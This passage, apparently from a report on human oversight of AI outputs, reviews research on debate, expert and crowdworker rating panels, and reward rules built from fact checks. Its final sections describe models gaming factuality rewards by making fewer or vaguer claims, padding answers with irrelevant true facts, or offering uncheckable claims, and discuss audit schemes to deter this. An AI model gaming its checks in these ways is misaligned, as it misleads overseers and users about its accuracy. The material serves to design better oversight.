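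The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long passage argue for both the right answer to a question and a wrong one. Readers who had not read the whole passage were no more accurate when given these arguments, but they were more accurate when given excerpts chosen by people. A follow-up that added a round of counter-arguments also found no benefit. Jain and colleagues similarly found that selected quotes helped raters more than reasoning and verdicts did.

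Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges could not read the passage and saw only the arguments and short quotes that human debaters chose to reveal. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a similar advantage with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

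Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help people who could manage without them, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two advocates are better than one. An AI system's justification is a one-sided argument, like a consultant's. The second comparison therefore matters to a developer whose raters can't check anything else, though it doesn't show that debate works better than reading the source.

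The speed camera example shows why access to the source matters. A judge without the council's report cannot know that it lists ten sites without cameras. An opponent who quotes that passage gives the judge the missing fact, and the debate succeeds. A rater who has the report could find the same passage without help, so the debate can only save time. Most real raters are somewhere in between, because they can open the source but don't have time to read it all.

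Judges without the source also need protection from invented quotes. If one debater makes up a figure and the other denies it, the judge can't check the text to see who is right. Software can prevent this by marking quotes that appear word for word in the text, as it did in Khan and colleagues' experiments. A genuine quote can still mislead out of context, as in Wen and colleagues' study, but an opponent can answer it by quoting the next sentence.

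McAleese and colleagues point out that much of this work uses multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues instead used factual claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), with human judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate between AI systems again produced more accurate judgements than a single AI adviser. The benefit was larger for judges with mainstream views, so opposing arguments did not remove the influence of judges' existing beliefs.

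In all of these debates, one side defends an answer that the researchers already know to be correct. A developer comparing two outputs cannot assume that either is correct. If both are wrong, the rater can only learn from a debate which one is better defended, unless the protocol lets the rater reject both.

### Arguments for and against each option

A single assistant can also present both sides, without a debate. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and chose the provision of German law that each post violated. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. Each person with AI help judged one illegal post for which the AI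 favoured the right provision and one for which it favoured a wrong one.

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The assistant still made the same mistake in the last column, where the wrong provision came with the stronger supporting arguments. Seeing arguments against that provision and for the alternatives was apparently enough for many people to reject it. The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one, and smaller when it had little to do with the post. Si and colleagues found the same trade-off. Workers who saw explanations for both sides did worse when ChatGPT was right and better when it was wrong.

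The drop from 86.7% to 82.0% could be chance. If the effect is real and this large, a single suggestion gives more correct choices overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Assuming the extra 32 seconds is the same when the AI is wrong, which the study did not test, avoiding one wrong choice takes less than five extra minutes if the AI is right half of the time and about 29 if it is right 80% of the time.

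These figures compare two kinds of AI help, so they don't establish that arguments on both sides are better than no help. The final sample also excluded people who had reported harmless posts, which removes some false alarms that a developer would want to count. Participants' written explanations didn't improve along with their choices. Two trained annotators scored the explanations and found no reliable difference between any of the three groups. A protocol that uses raters' explanations as well as their verdicts would have to check the explanations separately.

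## Choosing between domain experts and crowdworkers

A checklist or a critic can point a rater to a possible fault, but the rater still has to decide whether the fault is real. Sometimes that takes knowledge a rater can't pick up in a few minutes of searching. Developers can hire people who already have it, but experts are scarce and expensive, so it helps to know what they would contribute to a particular task.

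### What an expert adds

In a hypothetical case, a 78-year-old man with kidney disease and a painful knee asks whether he should take ibuprofen or paracetamol. An AI system recommends ibuprofen, citing a trial of 412 people with knee arthritis. In that trial, ibuprofen relieved pain better than paracetamol over six weeks, and side effects were about equally common. The trial exists and the answer reports its results accurately, but the trial excluded people with kidney disease.

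A doctor could reject this answer without opening the source, because doctors know that ibuprofen can harm kidneys that are already weak. A doctor who wasn't sure would know to check the trial's exclusion criteria or the prescribing guidance for ibuprofen. Doctors also know which errors matter. The missing warning about kidneys could put the man in hospital, whereas misstating the number of patients as 421 would be a factual error that hurts nobody.

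*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 rated pairs of AI answers released by Nvidia. The instructions for raters use a football example to show that the seriousness of errors matters more than their number. The question is who won the 2024 European Championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, while the other names England and gets both right. Raters should prefer the first, although it contains two errors and the second only one. Most people can see that naming the wrong winner is the more serious error, but fewer can make that kind of judgment about answers in medicine or law.

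Experts can give generalists each kind of knowledge separately, so a developer can test which kind a task needs. Generalists judge the same outputs with different kinds of help, and the developer compares their false approval rates with those of experts who judge the outputs directly.

| Help given to generalists | If it closes the gap with experts |
|---|---|
| A correct answer written by an expert | Experts can write one answer key per question |
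| Passages selected by an expert | Experts can choose the sources |
| A list of possible errors, graded by severity | Experts can write the criteria |
| All three, and a gap remains | Experts have to judge the outputs themselves |

The first three arrangements are cheaper because generalists can reuse an expert's work on many outputs. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of AI systems' answers to health questions, uses the third. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the scoring criteria for its 5,000 conversations. The survey also reports that leading models doubled their average score within a year but remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information. A rater who gives every error equal weight could easily overlook these weaknesses.

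### When web access is not enough

Rein and colleagues tested in 2023 how far a search engine can replace expertise. Their test, GPQA, has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in a field wrote the questions. Other experts in that field answered them, as did non-experts, who were experts in a different field and could search the web freely. The non-experts had much more time than most commercial raters get, but their accuracy was closer to chance than to the experts' accuracy.

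GPQA's non-experts were used to doing research, so general ability probably doesn't explain the gap between them and the in-field experts. They lacked knowledge of the subject and did not get it by searching. The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, because the question writers were trying to stump people from outside the field. Like the QuALITY reading test, GPQA measures how well people answer questions, not how well they judge an argument. The in-field experts also got many questions wrong, and later recognised some of their errors as clear mistakes.

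### Translators and crowdworkers on the same scale

Experts and crowdworkers can also differ in how strictly they judge. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) studied this using news translations from WMT, a yearly machine translation contest. Professional translators and crowdworkers saw the original next to the translation and scored every segment, roughly a sentence, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each of two language pairs had ten sets of translations, some by people and the rest by machines.

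| Translation | Professionals' score (rank) | Crowdworkers' score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, best human | 5.16 (1st) | 5.31 (1st) |
| English to German, freely reworded human | 4.32 (3rd) | 5.04 (5th) |
| English to German, best machine | 3.95 (4th) | 5.11 (3rd) |
| English to German, weakest machine | 3.32 (10th) | 4.85 (10th) |
| Chinese to English, second human | 4.29 (2nd) | 5.03 (7th) |
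| Chinese to English, crowdworkers' favourite machine | 3.98 (7th) | 5.11 (1st) |

The two groups gave the best German translation nearly the same score. They differed most on the weakest, which crowdworkers scored 1.5 points higher than professionals did. If a developer had accepted every set of translations that scored above 4.5, all ten German sets would have passed on the crowdworkers' scores, but only two on the professionals'.

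The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because each segment had three professional ratings but only one from a crowdworker, and just six professionals worked on each language pair. Averaging more ratings reduces noise, which could account for some changes in rank, but it can't explain why crowdworkers rated poor translations so generously. The crowdworkers either missed the errors or didn't think they mattered.

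Crowdworkers also seem to underrate freely reworded translations. Linguists had rephrased existing German translations as much as they could. Professionals ranked the results above every machine translation system, while crowdworkers ranked them below two of the systems. Freitag and colleagues say this supports the view that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. Raters who don't know a subject may similarly underrate correct reasoning that is unfamiliar to them.

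*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated a well-known evaluation that used bilingual crowdworkers to support the claim that machines translated as well as people. The repeat compared professional translators with untrained bilinguals because non-experts might miss subtle differences. It found that professionals can tell human translations from machine ones, which Freitag and colleagues later confirmed.

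A second group of professional translators marked up to five individual errors in each segment and recorded the type and severity of each. A major error usually carried a penalty of five points, a minor error one point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. Punctuation errors that changed the meaning counted as major, such as leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma". Because the errors are recorded separately from their weights, a developer can change the weights later without collecting new ratings.

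The two professional groups ranked the systems in much the same order, but their scores for single segments correlated at only about 0.5. Expert ratings, like the cheaper measures in earlier sections, are more reliable as averages than as labels for single outputs.

### How researchers treat citations

Visitors to Search Arena, who did not have to check sources, rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature. Its first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training. The site has collected more than 20,000 votes. The table compares the two sites' Bradley-Terry coefficients, where a positive number means that answers with more of a feature tended to win.

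| Feature of the answer | Public voters on Search Arena | Researchers on SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Researchers seem to have penalised bad citations, but only modestly. If the features are scaled as they were for Search Arena, an answer that scores one unit higher on irrelevant or contradicting citations than an otherwise equal one would still win about 46% of the time. An AI model, o4-mini, decided which citations supported the text, so its mistakes also affect these numbers.

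Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They estimated each feature's effect while holding the others fixed, including length and how much of an answer's content the other answer lacked. An answer won 1.8 percentage points more often when its citations were spread over more sources (by one standard deviation), but 3.5 points less often when it had more citations in total.

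The second result seems to contradict the small positive coefficient for citation count in the table, probably because the original analysis did not hold the spread of sources fixed. When the spread is fixed, answers with more citations mostly cite the same papers again, which researchers may find tiresome. A reward model trained on raw citation counts would not distinguish these repeats from citations to new papers.

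Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, judged by PhD-level annotators. These experts marked answers down by about 10 points per standard deviation of mismatch between the in-text citations and the reference list. None of the four AI judges tested penalised mismatches as strongly. But a reader can spot a mismatch without opening any source, so the penalty doesn't prove that the experts checked whether sources supported the claims. Length had a larger effect than any citation feature, at 21 points. All 169 pairs compared the same two models, so the length effect may partly reflect which model wrote the answer.

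The reanalysis measures associations, and none of its features records whether a source supports a claim. Hou and colleagues warn that experts also use shortcuts when judging citations, and recommend giving experts explicit criteria and tools that show the relevant passages.

### Separating expertise from everything else

The two voting sites differ in too many other ways to attribute their different results to expertise. SciArena gives both AI systems the same retrieved papers and removes formatting such as bold type and bullet points. Search Arena's systems find their own sources, which include blogs and social media. The questions, the models and the procedures for labelling citations also differ, and SciArena's first voters had training. Any of these differences could make voters pay more attention to whether a citation is relevant.

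A fairer test would show both groups the same pairs of answers, with the same interface and instructions. Even then, researchers might do better because they read more carefully. Having each researcher judge questions both inside and outside their own field would rule that out. If chemists do better than biologists on chemistry, and the reverse holds for biology, carefulness can't explain both results. GPQA comes close to this design because its non-experts were experts in other subjects.

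### Building a panel

Several recent projects show how developers recruit experts and combine their verdicts. One is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. Experts compare an AI system's work, such as a document or spreadsheet, with an experienced professional's, without being told which is which.

| Project | Requirement for experts | Ratings per item | Reported agreement |
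|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experience in the relevant occupation | 3 | 71% |
| Wang and colleagues, science and mathematics | Degree in a relevant subject | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two peer-reviewed papers | 2, in a test of agreement | 82% (weighted kappa 0.76) |

Screening usually starts with credentials. Patwardhan and colleagues required the people who wrote their tasks to have at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. Applicants also had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten got to contribute. For a rating project, the quiz should include justifications with known faults, because a doctor who knows a great deal of medicine may still approve a citation without opening it.

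The next step is to match each item to an expert in its subject, for which a broad label such as "scientist" is too coarse. When three of SciArena's creators reviewed 150 votes from the public, they couldn't judge 17 of them because they didn't know the subject. The scoring in the EduPanel study gave teachers no option to say that they couldn't judge an item, and all of them accepted a wrong account of when DNA replicates. Raters need an "outside my field" button that sends the item to someone else, and they should lose no pay for using it.

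Experts should each record a verdict and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's. They can then discuss the case, and one rater may supply a fact that another lacked. But discussion can also let a confident or senior rater persuade colleagues who were right to change their verdicts. If the software keeps the first verdicts, the developer can check whether discussion made the verdicts more accurate or only more similar.

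How the remaining disagreements are handled strongly affects the labels. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped any pair on which even those three were far apart. They acknowledge that this helped produce their high kappa. Even if five raters chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would choose the same answer, so keeping the three ratings that agree most would always produce perfect agreement.

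Dropping disputed pairs removes careless ratings, but it can also remove the rating of the one person who opened the source and found that it didn't support the justification. It also removes many of the difficult cases that a developer hired experts to settle. For justifications, it is safer to send a lone objection to an adjudicator, who checks only the fault the objector named, decides whether it is real, and writes down why.

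Panel size also involves a trade-off. Nvidia's data came from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and territories, who averaged only about 20 to 30 ratings each on the pairs that survived filtering. That is too few to measure any one person's accuracy well. Freitag and colleagues had six professionals per language pair, each of whom rated thousands of segments. A group that small is easy to calibrate, but each person's habits affect a sixth of the data.

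### Why experts disagree

Agreement of 71% is lower than it sounds, because chance alone would produce about 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues also had more experts rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's. These experts preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings, called it bad in roughly another quarter, and called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3%. Most often, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

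Carelessness explains only part of such disagreement. Researchers on SciArena repeated their own verdict 94% of the time when they judged the same pair of answers again at least two weeks later, but two researchers with similar backgrounds agreed only 82% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from stable views about what makes an answer good, and asking the same people to try harder would not remove it.

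Severity is one of these stable differences. In Freitag and colleagues' study of Chinese-to-English translation, the most lenient professional recorded 29% fewer error points than average and the harshest 26% more. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the agreement between pairs of those translators as about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese. The same person should judge both answers in a comparison, because if a harsh rater judges one and a lenient rater the other, the result reflects the raters more than the answers.

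Experts also care about more than correctness. In the OpenAI benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for its formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. An expert's preference may therefore reflect how a spreadsheet looks more than whether its figures are right. Experts should judge the reasoning before choosing between answers, much as GopherCite's raters first judged whether the evidence supported each answer.

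### When models do as well as experts

On some tasks, an AI system's work is already about as good as a professional's. In 2025, experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work in the OpenAI benchmark to be as good as the human version or better, and newer models have probably passed that level. The tasks came with full instructions and needed no conversation with a client. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers left out some of the context.

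Producing good work and judging it are different skills. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. A more recent study, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), reports that a small Gemini model matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

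Models did worse at judging answers about scientific literature. The best model Zhao and colleagues tested, o3, matched researchers' preferences 65% of the time, much less often than two researchers agreed with each other. o3 dates from early 2025, and its successors may do better.

If a model judges as well as the average expert, paying experts to repeat its comparisons adds little. Experts are more useful where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, where even a 3% share of catastrophic failures matters. Crowdworkers may become redundant sooner. Freitag and colleagues found that many automatic scoring programs available in 2020 agreed with professionals' error-based rankings better than a translation contest's original human ratings did. Crowdworkers produced those original ratings for one of the two language pairs, and a mix of researchers and translators produced them for the other.

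### What specialists cost

In the OpenAI benchmark, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work when they were new to the task. At median US wages for the occupations involved, about $47 an hour, that costs $86. Patwardhan and colleagues say the market price is probably higher because their experts were unusually experienced. To score one model, they collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. If every comparison took 109 minutes, scoring would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. The actual figure should be lower, since an expert who already knows the task can assess the next attempt faster.

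These were large pieces of work, often with several files, so a short justification would take far less time.

AI laboratories have been moving towards specialists despite the expense. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI was laying off many of its generalist "AI tutors" and planned to expand its team of specialists. A month later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers to help train its models to build financial models. In 2026, Infobae described training platforms recruiting doctors and lawyers. Wang and colleagues argue that if firms with the strongest AI models still hire specialists to label data, the labels must be worth something. They say that Scale AI, which supplied most of their raters, sets pay by project, required skills and local cost of living.

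A higher wage doesn't ensure better labels. In Nvidia's data, agreement between raters (kappa) was almost the same for science and mathematics questions, which required raters with a relevant degree, and general questions, which did not. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the questions differed and the filter had already removed the worst disagreements. The project also skipped every request for medical, legal or financial advice, where expert judgement might have mattered most.

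### A panel for a medical answer

For the ibuprofen answer, a developer could have crowdworkers check what the source says and physicians decide whether the recommendation follows from it.

| Who | Task | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Two crowdworkers, separately | Find the trial and check each cited claim against it | All the claims match the report |
| The same crowdworkers | Copy the passages on who took part, who could not, and for how long | Adults aged 40 to 70; nobody with kidney disease; six weeks |
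| Two physicians, separately | Decide whether the conclusion follows for this patient, and what is missing | First: no, the trial excluded patients like him, and ibuprofen could harm his kidneys. Second: yes, the trial is sound |
| A kidney specialist | Decide whether the first physician's objection is right | It is, and the error is dangerous. Reject |

The crowdworkers only have to copy out the exclusion, which the form always requires, so they don't need to know why it matters. A third crowdworker settles any difference between the first two. If a cited claim fails, the justification fails too, and the physicians don't need to see it unless the developer also wants them to judge the advice itself.

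The physicians see the question, the answer and the copied passages, with a link to the full report. They can still base an objection on something that no passage mentions, such as a larger trial with the opposite result. The second physician's mistake is easy to make because the trial is sound. Asking about "this patient" makes the mistake less likely, and the rule for objections limits its effect.

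A hypothetical example shows how much that rule matters. Suppose a quarter of the answers that reach the physicians rest on a bad inference. Each physician independently notices 70% of these and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones. The specialist upholds 90% of the correct objections and 20% of the mistaken ones.

| Rule for rejecting an answer | Bad inferences approved | Sound inferences approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
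|---|---|---|---|
| One physician decides | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| Both physicians must object | 51% | 99% | 15% |
| Any objection goes to the specialist | 18% | 96% | 6% |

Requiring both physicians to object is worse than relying on one, because it overrules a physician who notices a fault the other missed. If every objection goes to the specialist, the protocol approves fewer bad inferences and more sound ones than a single physician would. The results will be worse if the physicians tend to miss the same faults, which is likely when they trained in the same specialty. Pairing a general practitioner with a physician from the relevant specialty should help.

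The division of work also saves physicians' time. In the earlier example, checking an answer's six cited claims took nine minutes. Suppose judging the inference takes four minutes and the specialist needs five per objection. At these error rates, about 37% of answers go to the specialist, so each answer takes an average of about 10 minutes of physicians' time, plus 18 minutes from the two crowdworkers. If both physicians also checked the citations, physicians' time would rise to about 28 minutes.

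The copied passages are the weak point. If both crowdworkers miss the line about kidney disease, the physicians are judging an incomplete record, and a busy physician may not follow the link. Physicians should open the full source for a random sample of answers. Whenever they find something important that the form did not ask for, the developer should add a field for it.

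## Turning the results of checks into a reward

The kidney specialist's rejection of the answer that recommended ibuprofen has no effect on the AI system until the developer converts it into a reward. A bad conversion rule can waste the panel's work. For example, a rule that only counts failed claims can rank a dangerous answer with one failed claim above a safe answer with two trivial mistakes.

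### One pair of answers under different rules

Suppose the system gives two answers to the man with kidney disease and a painful knee. Answer A recommends ibuprofen. Five of its six claims describe the trial accurately, but the sixth, that the result applies to him, is wrong. Answer B recommends paracetamol because ibuprofen could harm his kidneys. Two of its six claims, the number of patients in a trial and the year it was published, are wrong but incidental. A reward model trained on unchecked preferences gives A 2 points and B 1 point, which corresponds to a prediction that 73% of raters would prefer A.

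| Rule | A (ibuprofen) | B (paracetamol) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Veto: −3 if a central claim fails | −3.0 | 1.0 | B |
| Deduct 0.5 for each failed claim | 1.5 | 0.0 | A |
| Add 2 × the share of claims that pass | 3.7 | 2.3 | A |
| Add 2 if the recommendation is sound | 2.0 | 3.0 | B |
| Change the preference label to B | set by refitting | set by refitting | B, if the reward model learns it |

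The flat deduction widens A's lead because B has more errors, although A has the only error that could put the man in hospital. Weighting errors by severity fixes this. The professional translators in Freitag and colleagues' study counted five points for a major error and one for a minor error. If each error point deducts half a point of reward, A's reward falls to −0.5 and B's to 0, so B wins.

A veto is the safest rule for dangerous errors, but it can leave the training algorithm with nothing to learn from. Many developers now use an algorithm that samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the answers fail the veto, they all get the same reward, and the algorithm can't tell a near miss from a disaster. With four answers per question and a system that passes 10% of the time, this happens for about 66% of questions. *Reasoning Models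 Hallucinate More* (2025) gives partial credit to avoid such sparse feedback. Its reward for an output with N sentences is

reward = score for a correct answer + (1/N) × (sum of the sentences' factuality scores)

where a language model scores each sentence by whether the supplied evidence supports it. But an average treats all sentences alike, so it has the same weakness as the fourth rule in the table.

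The rules also differ in how many checks they need. To apply a veto, a deduction or a correctness score directly, the developer has to check every answer produced during training. One training run described below produced about 16,000 answers. At nine minutes per answer, the time needed to check six cited claims, people would need roughly 2,400 hours to check them all, so in practice software does it. To change labels, the developer has to check only the pairs that raters compare, as in GopherCite's training, but the reward model then has to generalise correctly from those pairs.

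### Adding correctness to preference

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested a reward that adds check results to a preference score:

reward = λ × preference score + sum of (weight × result) over the checks used

λ and all the weights are 1. A language model reads the instruction and selects which checks to run. One check covers facts. Another covers explicit requirements, such as a word limit, and for these the model writes and runs a short program. To reduce the number of searches, the fact check covers only claims on which the two answers differ. It can therefore pick the better answer but miss an error that both contain, and training will reward that error too.

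On three tests of choosing the better of two answers, the combined system averaged 72.5% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the preference model alone. When the researchers skipped the steps of the fact check and had the same language model score the answers directly, accuracy on one test, RM-Bench, fell from 73.1% to 54.0%.

However, the best version checked facts against the language model's own memory instead of looking them up. Giving it Google search lowered the average to 70.3%, possibly because the results contained irrelevant material. Its "correctness signal" is therefore partly a second model's judgment, which may share the trained model's errors.

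Peng and colleagues also used a smaller version of the system to train a 7-billion-parameter model. This smaller version scored eight of the model's own answers to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair.

| Training pairs chosen by | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 54.8% | 39.5% |
| Preference score alone | 51.6% | 44.4% |
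| Preference score plus checks | 55.3% | 48.5% |

Training on preference alone made the model worse at general knowledge, and the checks prevented that. But when the pairs came from other models' answers, the TruthfulQA score was slightly lower with checks (44.1%) than without them (45.0%).

Another approach replaces the single overall preference with verdicts on separate principles. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used written comments that Nvidia had collected on about 40,000 pairs of answers. A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no verdicts on named principles, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and had to quote the words supporting each verdict. The researchers discarded verdicts of "partially". They kept a principle only if every other person who commented on the answer had raised a similar one, which reduced 1.2 million principles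 to about 100,000. They then trained reward models to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle, an approach they call binary flexible feedback.

These reward models did better than Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. They scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, another test of picking the better answer. Peng and colleagues used only parts of these two tests, so their results aren't comparable with these. The researchers also used the method to train Qwen3-32B, an open model, which matched or beat OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three benchmarks of general response quality.

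The main benefit for a developer who wants to reward checked justifications is that accuracy gets its own verdict. A fluent answer can receive "clarity: yes" but "accuracy: no", and the developer can withhold the reward whenever the accuracy verdict is "no". But "accuracy: yes" records only what a commenter wrote. Three volunteers compared 126 extracted verdicts with the original comments, and their majority vote agreed with 88.9% of the verdicts. This shows that the extraction was mostly faithful to the comments, but the comparison did not test whether the comments were right.

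### Passing checks without becoming more truthful

Once checks affect the reward, a system can earn more by making claims that pass the checks more easily. The simplest way is to make fewer claims. If the reward is the share of claims that a source supports, an answer with one safe claim scores 100%, higher than the 90% for an answer with 18 supported claims and two unsupported ones.

Wei and colleagues, who introduced the SAFE procedure for checking long answers, proposed a score called F1@K to deal with this. Let S be the number of supported facts in an answer, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported facts that a reader would want. Then

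precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the score is 0 if S is 0. With K = 20, an answer with one supported fact and no others has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.05, so it scores 0.10. The answer with 18 supported and two unsupported facts scores 0.90.

K is hard to choose because the number of facts an answer needs varies, from one for a question about a date to perhaps 50 for a biography. VeriScore, a later checking procedure, measures recall similarly, by dividing the number of supported claims by a constant set for each dataset. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) consider this constant somewhat arbitrary and point out that it lets recall exceed 1. F1@K avoids the second problem by capping recall at 1, but not the first.

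F1@K can also reward a system for padding an answer with trivia. If K is still 20, an answer with 20 supported facts and five false ones scores 0.89. Adding 25 true but pointless facts raises the score to 0.95, even though the five false claims remain. SAFE's relevance filter helps only if the model that applies it is strict.

Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail, although it contained almost no information about Wildes.

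Their solution was to reward three things at once. If F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims, the reward for a properly formatted answer is

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. VeriScore supplied F and T by extracting claims and checking them against Google results. It originally took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward and tested each resulting model on six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

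| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
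| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The third row has the highest factual precision but the lowest win rate in the table. Chen and colleagues found that this version included more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding a relevance judge lowered precision by a few points but made the answers better than the original model's.

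The researchers warn that rewarding precision alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers, but the precision-only version in the table gave more supported claims than the original model. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason. It prevents division by zero, but it also gives an answer with one correct claim a reward of only 0.5, while an answer with 50 correct claims gets 0.98.

No people checked these results, because human verification would have cost too much. A small Llama model judged relevance during training and GPT-4o did the final evaluation, so the win rate doesn't just reflect one judge's biases. The improvement in precision was measured less independently, since both training and evaluation used VeriScore, though with different models running it.

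A system can also make its claims vaguer without reducing their number. "The drug cut deaths by a fifth in a trial of 3,000 patients" can fail a check in several ways, while "research suggests the drug may help some patients" can hardly fail. One defence is to list the points a useful answer must settle, before anyone sees the output, and to count a missing or evasive item as a failure. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training with a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question, alongside a preference score and a penalty for excessive length. Raters still need to compare the wording of a claim with the strength of its evidence. If the trials disagree, "may help some patients" could be the most accurate summary, and penalising it would encourage false precision.

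Claims that no rater can check are harder to deal with. An answer might appeal to unpublished company data or to what "most specialists privately think". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so a statement like this adds nothing to F or T and is not penalized, but it could still raise the score given by the judge of relevance.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) uses game theory to analyse a related problem. Two chatbots answer a question, but only one knows the answer, and a judge with partial knowledge tries to pick the informed one. The judge can reject a claim that contradicts what she knows. For example, someone who knows that Roman numerals had no zero can catch a supposed historian who says they had one. If both answers fit what she knows, she can't tell which chatbot is informed. In the best outcome for the judge, the informed chatbot tells the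 truth, and the uninformed one gives answers with the same overall distribution as true answers, so its answers look no less typical than true ones.

The model assumes that exactly one chatbot is informed, but in real comparisons both answers often come from the same system. It still suggests that a claim shouldn't earn full credit just for being consistent with what the rater already knows. A protocol can instead mark such a claim as "could not check", give it no reward, and withhold approval from any conclusion that depends on it. Ordinary reasoning that the rater can follow should not be marked this way.

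### Auditing a random share of claims

If checking every claim costs too much, a developer can check a random sample and make failures expensive. Suppose an unchecked false claim earns a reward of r, a false claim that a check catches costs P, and leaving the claim out earns 0. Let a be the share of claims audited and d the chance that an audit detects a false claim. The expected reward for a false claim is

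(1 − ad) × r − ad × P

which is below zero if

ad > r / (r + P)

With r = 1 and P = 4, the right-hand side is 0.2. If audits detect 80% of false claims, the developer must audit more than 25% of claims. Doubling the penalty to 8 lowers this threshold to about 14%.

The developer can't simply set the reward r to zero, because unchecked claims often make an answer more appealing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the number of fact-checkable claims was the best predictor of how persuasive a model was in political conversations. Prompting the most persuasive models to use more information also lowered the share of their claims that were accurate.

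The 25% threshold applies to claims that are always false, but many false claims are guesses that sometimes turn out right. Suppose a certain kind of claim is true with probability q, and true claims always earn r. Making such claims then has a negative expected reward only if

ad > r / ((1 − q)(r + P))

If guesses are right half of the time, the developer has to audit more than 50% of claims to deter guessing. If they are right 80% of the time, even auditing every claim isn't enough with these numbers. The developer could raise the penalty P, but a system trained with a very high penalty will also leave out claims that are probably true and useful.

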